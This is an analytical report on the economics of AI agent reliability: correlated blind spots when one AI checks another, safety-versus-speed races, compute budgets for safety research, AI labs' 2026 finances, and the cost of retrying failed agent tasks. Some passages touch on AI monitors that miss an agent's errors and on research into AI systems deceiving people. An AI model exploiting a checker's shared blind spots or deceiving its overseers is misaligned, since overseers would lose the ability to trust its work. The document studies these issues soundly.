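A company can use a second AI to check the first, and this gets cheaper as compute grows, but it works well only if the two make different mistakes. If an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong and an independent checker catches nine in ten errors, errors in 1% of tasks go undetected. If the checker instead misses half of the errors because it shares the agent's blind spots, and catches nine in ten of the rest, the figure is 5.5%. Catalini and colleagues think similar models will share many blind spots, so a company could believe it had checked its work when the checker had mostly repeated the agent's mistakes.

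The model shows how cheap automation could lead to hidden risk, but not how likely this is. It assumes that alignment declines in unchecked work and that using AI to check AI carries a heavy penalty, and there are no measured values for either. The paper cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the prediction about junior jobs, but it doesn't show that companies are already running short of people who can check AI's work.

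The claim that human checking stays expensive is also much stronger for some kinds of work than others. People can confirm a mathematical proof or a predicted protein structure without understanding how an AI found it. Catalini and colleagues accept this and suggest ways to make other checking cheaper, such as tools that summarise an agent's behaviour for experts and simulated practice for people who no longer learn on the job. They also recommend designing agents to fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can supervise them.

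Their most market-friendly suggestion is to make companies liable for the damage and let them insure against it. A provider could then sell a guaranteed result, and the better it could check its agents, the more work it could afford to guarantee. Customers could buy reliability through a contract, without inspecting the model. But this business would develop because the law made companies pay for failures.

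In the example, agents left no work unchecked when compute was at 0.4, but some went unchecked when compute doubled. If companies really are short of chips, the runaway risk zone should therefore grow more slowly. That benefit would come from running fewer agents, and the agents themselves might be no better aligned.

The theory would be seriously weakened if the cost of checking fell about as fast as the cost of automation across many kinds of work, including work where mistakes take years to appear. It would also be weakened if different AI systems made mostly unrelated mistakes, or if deployers that faced little liability still paid for thorough checks as they used more agents.

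### Speed against safety

Checking also takes time, which may matter more to an AI company than the money. Companies that delay a model for further testing risk losing customers to less cautious rivals. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pressure between countries, whose governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important.

A race to release models can leave every company earning less. Suppose two companies each have a model ready and could spend three more months testing it. If both test, each earns $10 billion. If only one tests, it earns $5 billion and the company that releases immediately earns $14 billion. If both release immediately, accidents drive away some customers and each earns $8 billion. Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by releasing immediately, so both do, and each earns $2 billion less than if both had tested.

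Customers can change the outcome if they punish carelessness. Suppose they distrust untested models so much that a company earns only $9 billion by releasing one while its rival tests, compared with $10 billion if both test. Each company then prefers to test if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to rush, it does better by rushing too, because it earns $8 billion instead of $5 billion. So even if optimists are right that customers value safety, a standard that binds every company may still be needed. A company might support such a rule out of self-interest, since it would protect the $10 billion.

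Voluntary standards could also help companies trust each other. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, but there is little evidence yet on how well common safety measures work in the long term. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training, while Anthropic, one of its closest rivals, saw no need to pause. OpenAI's pause counts against any claim that competition makes caution impossible. The argument from speed would be weaker still if OpenAI lost few customers to companies that kept going, though several such cases would be much better evidence than one.

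### The competition for chips inside a company

Safety research competes for compute with uses that bring in money sooner. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute between capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra for safety must come from one of the other two. Safety research costs more when compute is scarce. An experiment that takes 100,000 chip-hours costs $200,000 if the company can always rent more chips at $2 an hour. If it can't, and customers would pay $5 for each chip-hour, the same experiment costs $500,000 in lost sales.

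Scarce compute makes it more valuable to prevent failed attempts, so it favours alignment work that soon saves more chip-hours than it uses. But it also makes every other kind of safety research more expensive, which complicates the argument that scarcity makes alignment commercially necessary. A company short of chips could sensibly spend more on stopping its coding agent from repeating failed steps and less on studying whether future systems might deceive people.

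The best-known case is OpenAI's July 2023 promise of compute for a new team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured, spread over four years. One person familiar with the team's work said nobody had told the team whether this meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

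Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI's promise of 20% for safety covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023. A promise of this kind sets aside a fixed amount, so its share of the total shrinks as the company grows. If a company with 100,000 chips sets aside 20%, or 20,000 chips, those chips are only 2% of the total once it has a million.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. They said that OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. The team still did some research, including experiments in which a weaker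 model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Later in 2024, it told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still honouring it. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said many teams would contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, a much narrower purpose than AI safety in general. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise.

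The episode is good evidence that a public pledge doesn't protect safety research from other demands on a company's chips. It is weaker evidence of why the team lost out. Kahn's sources were anonymous and mostly described the dispute from the team's side. Five of them said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Without Sutskever, the team had no one with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Office politics and commercial pressure may both have played a part.

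Companies have since published a little more about how they use compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how labs divide their compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development took about two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute that week, safety work took about 4% of the total. A single week can't show whether the share is rising or falling, and the figure depends on what the company counts as safety.

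OpenAI's new monitoring, a different kind of safety work, adds about 20% to its compute use, as Constantin reported. This figure is unrelated to the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023. A 20% overhead would add $2 million to a $10 million computing bill. OpenAI's willingness to pay it is evidence against the claim that companies always cut safety work when compute is expensive. But monitoring, like moderation, does not make the model itself better aligned.

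Better records could settle much of this dispute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips do and publish the share of computing that goes to each purpose. The claim that scarcity reduces safety research's share would look right if that share fell in months when a company was turning customers away for lack of chips and recovered when new chips arrived, and wrong if it held steady throughout. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error in these figures to about 6%, which may be too coarse to track a safety share that is itself about 6%.

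## Whether compute limits what AI companies can sell

Both sides of this dispute assume that AI companies are short of compute. Optimists about alignment say the shortage makes failed attempts expensive, and pessimists say it makes safety research expensive. But people use "short of compute" for three different problems, and a failed attempt loses the provider a sale in only one of them.

### Price, capacity and finance

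A price limit applies when running a task costs more than the result is worth to the buyer. Suppose a shop would pay up to $3 for an agent to handle a customer's complaint, but the tokens cost $4. The shop won't buy, even if the provider has idle chips.

A capacity limit applies when a buyer would pay more than the task costs, but the provider can't get the chips to run it at any ordinary price. A finance limit applies when a firm expects to profit from more capacity and could get it built, but can't raise the money.

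| Limit | Signs that it binds | Signs that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Buyers ration AI or switch to cheaper models | Buyers pay far more than the cost of serving them |
| Capacity | Providers turn paying customers away, or pay well above the usual rent for chips | Chips stand idle, or providers cut prices to attract more use |
| Finance | Builders delay or cancel projects for lack of money | Firms raise much more than they are about to spend |

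The limits affect each other. When chips run short, rents go up, so for some customers the shortage shows up as a high price. Data centres take a long time to build, so if a builder can't borrow this year, its customers may be short of chips the year after next.

AI subscriptions usually cap how much a customer can use in a few hours or a week, either because of pricing or because the provider is short of chips. Even a provider with spare chips would want a cap, because otherwise someone paying $20 a month could use $500 of compute. If customers who reach the cap can continue by paying for extra tokens, the cap is about price. The provider has probably run out of chips if customers can't get more usage at any price.

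### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is the best test case because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American regulators require, on 26 October 2026, and an amendment a week later that added third-quarter results. The figures below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

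| Billions of dollars | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | +0.97 | −0.57 |

Anthropic blamed the fall in revenue per dollar of compute spending mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Between the two quarters, compute spending rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of compute spending came with only about $1.26 of extra revenue.

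The operating loss makes the business look weaker than it was because it includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's adjusted operating margin, which also excludes stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

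Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much extra it paid for the short-term compute, but its second-quarter spending allows a rough estimate. If Anthropic had spent the same share of revenue on compute in the third quarter as in the second, it would have spent $8.15 billion, about $1.7 billion less than it did. If the whole difference was a premium on short-term chips, the company paid $5.0 billion for what would normally have cost $3.3 billion, or about 50% extra. The true premium could be lower, because price cuts also reduced revenue and some of the new chips may have gone to research. It could be higher if Anthropic's models became cheaper to run over the summer.

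All these compute figures include research, and serving customers costs much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents of each dollar of its $16.28 billion revenue. The growth rates in the same article imply that serving took nearly 90 cents of each dollar a year earlier, since revenue had grown 14-fold while the cost of serving had little more than doubled. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 as a whole, 60 cents, falls between the two.

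On average, Anthropic's customers now pay nearly seven times what it costs to serve them. Some heavy subscribers may still use more compute than they pay for, but the cost of inference doesn't prevent Anthropic from selling at a profit. This margin also weakens the simplest argument that compute costs make reliability commercially necessary. If a fifth of inference went on failed attempts in both periods, preventing them would have saved 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025 but only 3 cents in early 2026.

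### Whether the money will run out

Anthropic has promised to pay for far more compute than it uses now. Reports on the October filing gave different totals, partly because some counted only contracts for computing services and others added leases on chips and data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

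The total is about 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but the payments stretch over as much as two decades. The company expects to pay $69.8 billion of it in the 12 months after September 2026. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion, slightly less than that payment, which would leave nothing for salaries. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or spend its savings. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, it would have to earn about $120 billion in those 12 months.

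Finance doesn't limit Anthropic at present. Nolan reported that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it received $91.6 billion from its public share offering and about $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Together, these would cover nearly four years of payments at the coming year's rate. Anthropic also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

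Part of this money came from Anthropic's suppliers. The buyers in the private sale included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google, which all sell chips or computing services. If they lost faith in the AI business, Anthropic could lose investors and favorable supply terms at the same time.

Other companies also carry much of the financial risk of building data centres. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. Its partners borrow to build the data centres, and their lenders rely on Anthropic's promise to pay the rent.

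Some of those partners may struggle to borrow. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still fall through, for instance if a supplier fails to get financing, facilities or official approval. The cloud company Lambda would lose $34.9 billion of its contract if it couldn't secure the lease on its facility. In October, Elon Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies that don't have substantial revenue from other businesses besides AI data centres. His company SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, so it benefits when customers doubt that smaller suppliers can deliver. But Anthropic also added a warning about its partners' financing to the amended filing. If those partners can't borrow enough, Anthropic could run short of computing capacity after 2027, when nearly all of the uncertain payments fall due.

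OpenAI depends much more on investors. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). In the previous quarter, it lost $10.1 billion on revenue of about $6.7 billion, according to figures relayed in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Its loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, but its total loss grew because costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

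These losses include the cost of developing new models, so they don't show whether OpenAI makes money on the customers it serves. They do mean that OpenAI would have to cut its spending sharply if investors stopped funding it. The comparison with Anthropic also slightly overstates Anthropic's sales relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales of its models as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of the sales in some partnerships.

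### How scarce chips were in 2026

Anthropic's short-term purchases are the best evidence of a shortage. A company that could rent enough chips at the usual price wouldn't pay far above that price for another $5.0 billion of compute. Cape Fear Advisors noted that SpaceX earned almost exactly $5.0 billion in the same quarter from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg had identified as Anthropic. At full delivery, the SpaceX contracts would cost about $3.1 billion a month.

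Anthropic also told investors that the market for compute was "intensely competitive". Anthropic gets most of its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell their own AI products and could put their own needs first, so being able to pay for compute doesn't guarantee getting it.

Four major AI services had 51 seriously disrupted days between them in the first quarter of 2026, up from six in the first quarter of 2025, according to an Ookla analysis reported in ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Ookla, a company that measures internet services, counted a day as seriously disrupted if a service received more than 10 times its usual number of problem reports from users on the website Downdetector. Claude had 39 of the 51 days, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

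This is weaker evidence of a chip shortage than it may seem. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, so its usual number was probably low, and a product that gains many users can pass 10 times a low number without getting much worse. Outages also have other causes, such as faulty software updates. To distinguish a chip shortage from these other explanations, providers could publish how many paid requests they refused or delayed because all their chips were busy, and at what times of day. The times matter because a shortage of two hours each afternoon is a much smaller commercial problem than one that lasts all week.

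The SpaceX purchases also show that a company willing to pay extra could still get chips. The shortage was therefore less severe than in the example of the $2 hour and the $5 sale, where the provider had no more hours to rent. Anthropic could still buy another hour, but perhaps for $3 instead of $2.

Anthropic used less than a third of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, so it could have served far more customers by doing less research. Each dollar of compute spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7. If enough customers had been waiting to buy at that price, moving $1 billion of compute from research to serving them would have raised sales by almost $7 billion.

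Anthropic seems to have done the opposite, giving research a larger share of its compute than in 2025. It may have had few customers waiting, or it may have valued research more than immediate sales because customers will want a new model next year. Probably both were partly true. In either case, compute limits sales and research combined, and a company decides how much of the shortage affects its customers.

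### Demand, idle chips and falling prices

During the supposed shortage, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter and OpenAI's rose almost 50%. This growth doesn't rule out a capacity limit. If demand doubles while capacity grows by half, sales rise by 50% and many customers still go without.

Anthropic's revenue grew by $6.8 billion in the second quarter but by only $5.4 billion in the third. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. This suggests that chips were not the only limit on sales, because a company with more demand than it can serve usually has little reason to lower prices. However, Anthropic may have wanted to stop large customers from moving to a rival.

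Other signs also point to weaker demand. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) used payments data from more than 85,000 American businesses to show that spending by the heaviest AI spenders peaked in July. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that two of Anthropic's largest corporate customers were trying to reduce their employees' use of its models. Both sell AI products themselves, so they had reasons beyond cost. Mowshowitz attributed the slower quarter partly to disappointing Claude models and stronger competition. OpenAI's growth sped up because of demand for its newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A chip shortage alone would hardly explain the contrast between the two companies.

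Many buyers were already limiting their spending. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported that the consulting firm had set a monthly cap of $29 per person, when some employees had been spending as much as $1,000. *'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'* (Kelly, 2026) described a survey by the software company Cloudera in which 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans that year because of token costs. The 89% probably overstates how much work buyers gave up, because Cloudera sells products to companies worried about how they run AI, and "redesigned" could mean anything from cancelling a project to choosing a smaller model. But the survey is consistent with Accenture's cap.

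Some of these buyers also have chips that often sit idle. A September 2026 survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) covered people who work at or consult for organisations with at least 100 employees. Among those who regularly run AI, 81% said their GPUs, the chips most often used for AI, were idle at least half the time. The share that considered the price per million tokens when choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11% to 23% in a month.

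Idle chips in thousands of separate companies don't help Anthropic much. It would have to find them, rent them and connect them, and the owners may need them back at the busiest hours. The owners can't use them to run Claude either, because Anthropic doesn't give out its models, but they can run open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company with idle chips then pays for little more than electricity and staff time for each extra task.

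Open-weight models therefore limit how much a shortage at the leading providers can hurt buyers. If a provider that handles a shop's customer complaints raises its price from $2 to $5 per complaint, and an open-weight model does the job nearly as well for $1 on a chip the shop already owns, the shop will switch. Open-weight models protect buyers much less when the work can only be done by the best models.

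The price of any fixed level of AI ability also keeps falling. The slowest rate in Epoch AI's estimate is a 9-fold drop per year. Even at that rate, the shop's $4 complaint would cost about 44 cents to handle a year later, well below the $3 the shop would pay. Price may therefore rule out a particular task for only months.

Buyers then tend to move on to harder tasks. If the price of a token falls 9-fold and a new agent uses 20 times as many tokens, the bill more than doubles. Prices also fall much more slowly for the newest models than for older levels of ability. Anthropic's $600 million of price cuts and discounts came to only about 3% of what its quarterly revenue would have been without them. Falling prices mainly help buyers who are satisfied with last year's ability. Buyers who always want the best model can be short of money for years, and their provider can be short of chips for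 just as long.

### What a saved token is worth

When chips are scarce, even a profitable company with a small inference bill has a reason to save tokens, because using chips for one job means refusing another.

Suppose customers pay a provider $6.80 for each $1 of compute used, roughly Anthropic's average in the first half of 2026. Suppose also that an agent wastes $1 of compute on a failed attempt for a subscriber. The subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, so the attempt brings in no extra money. The value of preventing the failure depends on what else the provider could do with the chips.

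| The provider's situation | Gain from saving $1 of compute |
|---|---|
| It can rent more chips at the usual price | $1.00 |
| It can rent more chips only at a 50% premium | $1.50 |
| It can't get more chips, and customers are waiting | $6.80 |
| It has spare chips that it must pay for anyway | Almost nothing |

The more profitable each sale is, the more a provider loses by turning a customer away. If two companies are both out of chips, the one with comfortable profits can therefore have a stronger reason to prevent waste than the one that barely breaks even.

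Billing by the token complicates this. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who paid according to use. These customers still pay the $6.80 when an agent fails on a job. If chips are plentiful, preventing the failure saves the provider $1 of compute but loses $6.80 of revenue. That leaves the provider $5.80 worse off, unless the customer buys something else or would have left in frustration. If other customers are waiting, the provider can sell the same compute to one of them and be no worse off.

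So a shortage of compute removes the short-term profit a provider makes from billing by the token for failed work, but it doesn't make preventing failures profitable. That happens if customers stay longer, buy more or accept a higher price because the model wastes less. The provider gains directly only where it pays for the wasted compute itself, as with flat subscriptions, guaranteed results and its own research.

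Long contracts for compute could eventually turn the shortage into a surplus. Anthropic must pay for much of its future compute whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, far less than its commitments. If demand fell short, failed attempts would mostly use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Anthropic would still want reliable products to win customers back, but it would no longer need reliability to save scarce compute.

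### Which limit binds, and for how long

Most businesses that buy AI are limited by price. They can get tokens, but decide some uses aren't worth the cost. Wasted tokens matter to them even when providers have enough chips, because each failure uses up money they could have spent on something else.

Anthropic ran out of compute at the long-term price in the summer of 2026, but it could get more by paying a higher price. Saving a dollar of compute was therefore probably worth about $1.50 to it, much less than the $6.80 it would have been worth if no more chips had been available. Anthropic was unlikely to be turning away a great many profitable customers, given the discounts and the large share of compute that went to research. The shortage may have been much worse at particular hours.

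OpenAI's losses make funding its most obvious weakness, though investors were still covering its losses in the third quarter. Funding already looks like a serious limit for some smaller companies that build data centres. It could become one for Anthropic if its revenue stopped growing before its largest payments fell due.

The capacity limit could ease during 2027. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, including data centres that partners will run for it alone. Either side can end the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gives notice as soon as it can and keeps growing, its shortage was probably temporary. If it keeps paying the higher rent into 2028 while its long-term capacity arrives on time, demand will have exceeded the capacity it has already ordered, and compute will be a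 lasting limit on what it can sell.

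## What failed attempts add to the cost of a finished task

Failures matter to the argument from cost only if they use a lot of compute, however scarce chips are. A failed attempt uses compute, and somebody usually has to spend time finding out that it failed. If nobody finds out, the faulty work may also do damage. Only the compute expense depends much on the price of chips.

### A formula for retries

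Suppose a buyer runs an agent on a task, checks the result, and starts again from scratch if the result is wrong. Let *c* be the compute cost of one attempt, *v* the cost of checking it and *p* the chance that it succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, the buyer needs 1/*p* attempts on average, just as someone rolling a die needs six rolls on average to get a six. The buyer pays for and checks each attempt, so

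cost per finished task = (*c* + *v*) / *p*

If each attempt costs $2 in compute and $3 to check, and has an 80% chance of success, a finished task costs $6.25 on average. If the chance of success falls to 40%, the average rises to $12.50.

This formula assumes that checks catch every failure. Let *m* be the share of failures that the checks miss, and *D* the damage that each missed failure does. Counting only correctly done tasks as finished,

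cost per finished task = [*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *D*] / *p*

If the checks on the 80% agent miss one failure in 20, and each missed failure does $1,000 of damage, the damage adds $12.50 to each finished task. That is twice the cost of the compute and the checking together. The damage has little to do with the size of the computing bill. An agent can delete a database with one short command, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) points out that deletions and wrong entries use few tokens but do disproportionate harm.

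Both formulas assume that a failed attempt uses as much compute as a successful one. The evidence suggests this is roughly right, though it may understate how much compute failures use. Liu and Li cite results from Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work by typing commands, in which longer runs did not reliably succeed more often. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in coding agents. A forum analysis of runs recorded by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that counting failed runs barely changed the typical cost for most models. It raised the cost for three OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, because their failed runs were expensive.

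If failures and successes cost the same, the share of compute that goes on failures is simply the failure rate.

### Why long tasks are expensive to retry

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for other lengths. He suggested that an agent has about the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, however far it has got, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The time horizon then works like a half-life. For a task of length *t* and a half-life *h*,

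*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of 4-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of 8-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 16-hour tasks. Ord thought this pattern might mean that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, but called the evidence for it "merely suggestive".

Under the half-life model, long tasks are very expensive to retry. The table below uses invented figures, with compute at $10 for each task-hour (work that would take a person an hour), free checking, and human labor at $120 an hour.

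| Length of task | Agent with a 4-hour half-life | Agent with an 8-hour half-life | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $12 | $11 | $120 |
| 4 hours | $80 | $57 | $480 |
| 8 hours | $320 | $160 | $960 |
| 16 hours | $2,560 | $640 | $1,920 |
| 32 hours | $81,920 | $5,120 | $3,840 |

Each attempt at the 16-hour task costs $160, a twelfth of the person's wage. But the agent with the 4-hour half-life needs 16 attempts on average to succeed, so each success costs $2,560, which is more than the person's wage. Doubling the half-life reduces the average number of attempts to four and the cost per success to $640.

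The agent and the person cost the same when the task is *h* × log₂(120/10) hours long, which is about 14.3 hours for the first agent. Halving the price of compute would raise this break-even length by one half-life, to 18.3 hours, while doubling the half-life would raise it to 28.7 hours. Making the agent more reliable by doubling its half-life therefore saves more than halving the price of compute on tasks longer than two of the original half-lives, and less on shorter tasks. On a 4-hour task, halving the price of compute cuts the cost from $80 to $40, while doubling the half-life cuts it only to $57.

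### Checkpoints

The $2,560 also reflects a bad way of working, in which nobody checks the result until the attempt ends and the agent starts over after every failure.

The buyer could instead split the task into four 4-hour stages and save the work whenever a stage passes a check. Each stage would need two $40 attempts on average, so the compute for the whole task would cost $320. Each check would add $30 if a person spent 15 minutes on it, regardless of the stage's length.

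| Number of stages | Compute | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,560 | $480 | $3,040 |
| 2 | $640 | $240 | $880 |
| 4 | $320 | $240 | $560 |
| 8 | $225 | $340 | $565 |
| 16 | $190 | $570 | $760 |

With four or eight stages, the agent costs less than a third of the person's $1,920, although it is no more reliable than before. With 16 stages, the checks cost three times as much as the compute, and the total goes back up.

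Checkpoints work only if someone can judge half-finished work. Software often comes with tests that make this possible. But a flaw in the design of a large system, or in a business plan, may not show until everything is in place.

Noticing failures sooner would also lower the cost. If the agent stopped as soon as it made a fatal mistake, an average attempt at the undivided 16-hour task would last only 5.4 task-hours, and each success would cost about $870. So about two-thirds of the original $2,560 pays for work the agent does after it has failed.

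### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The half-life model assumes that an agent fails at a constant rate as it works. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Agents failed at short tasks more often than a constant rate would suggest.

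Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, revised his view in February 2026 after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which engineers also use to describe how machines wear out. It adds one number, *k*, to the half-life model:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the same as the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail in each minute as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model and mostly around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

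With a *k* of 0.6, the agent with a 4-hour half-life succeeds on about 20% of 16-hour tasks, and each success costs about $790 instead of $2,560. The agent stays cheaper than the person on tasks of up to about 34 hours. Doubling its half-life is also less valuable, since that would cut the cost of the 16-hour task to about $460, while halving the price of compute would cut it to about $390. Doubling the half-life saves more than halving the price of compute only on tasks more than six times as long as the original half-life.

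Splitting the task still helps, but it saves less because the undivided task is cheaper. The saving depends on checking the work between stages. Without those checks, four fresh agents working in sequence would all succeed only about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent, because each new agent goes through the riskier early period again.

Other evidence suggests that the pattern depends on the work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) describes a test with 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a curve in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same fraction, as in the half-life model. In the other eight, success dropped sharply past a certain task length, and strong models were nearly perfect up to that point. Retrying tasks beyond that length wastes money at almost any price per attempt.

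A more serious problem with reading a failure rate off these curves is that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. For example, an agent with a 16-hour half-life on half of all tasks and a 1-hour half-life on the rest would succeed on 45% of 4-hour tasks and 36% of 8-hour tasks. With a single half-life, 45% would have fallen to 20%, so the agent seems to get more reliable as it works, even though its failure rate stays constant within each task.

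The distinction matters a lot for the cost of retries. At 8 hours, the easy tasks in this example need 1.4 attempts on average and the hard ones need 256. A buyer who knew only the 36% average success rate would budget for about three attempts per task, but retrying every task until it succeeded would take an average of about 129.

Repeated runs suggest that real tasks differ in this way. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which an agent's runs at the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent. The simple formula is therefore too optimistic for a buyer who keeps retrying. A sensible buyer would give up after one or two failures and pass the task to a person or a better model. That limits the compute wasted on failures, but the buyer must then pay for that person or model.

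Zhao also ran four experiments on two open-weight reasoning models, asking for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. The models did worse on the shared first steps when the task was longer. Much of this drop seemed to come from the longer lists of data that the longer task required. This suggests another benefit of splitting work into stages, since an agent may do the first quarter of a job better if it isn't given the rest at the same time.

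### A cheap model against a reliable one

A less reliable model can still be the better buy. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026 and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on software tasks from its own businesses. It reported that Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks on the first attempt, against 85.3% for Opus (Amazon, 2026). Amazon's cloud division also said Ergo did the work at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

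That ratio compares the average cost per task, and Amazon doesn't say whether the average includes failed runs. If it does, the average is the cost of an attempt, *c* in the formula. Ergo's average was $1.41, which implies about $14.10 for Opus. Dividing each by its pass rate gives $2.16 per success for Ergo and $16.53 for Opus, so Ergo's advantage shrinks from tenfold to a little under eightfold. Checking shrinks it further, because Ergo needs more attempts per success and someone has to check each one.

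| Cost of checking one attempt | Ergo, per finished task | Opus 5.5, per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.16 | $16.53 |
| $20 | $32.74 | $39.98 |
| $40 | $63.32 | $63.42 |
| $60 | $93.90 | $86.87 |

The two models cost the same when a check costs about $40, or just over 2.8 times the cost of one Opus run. At $120 an hour, that is 20 minutes of a person's time. Ergo is much cheaper if a program can test the code for almost nothing, but Opus is cheaper if an engineer has to read the code for half an hour.

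Missed failures could also make Opus cheaper, even if automatic checks were free. This would happen if the checks missed one failure in 20 and each missed failure did more than about $800 of damage.

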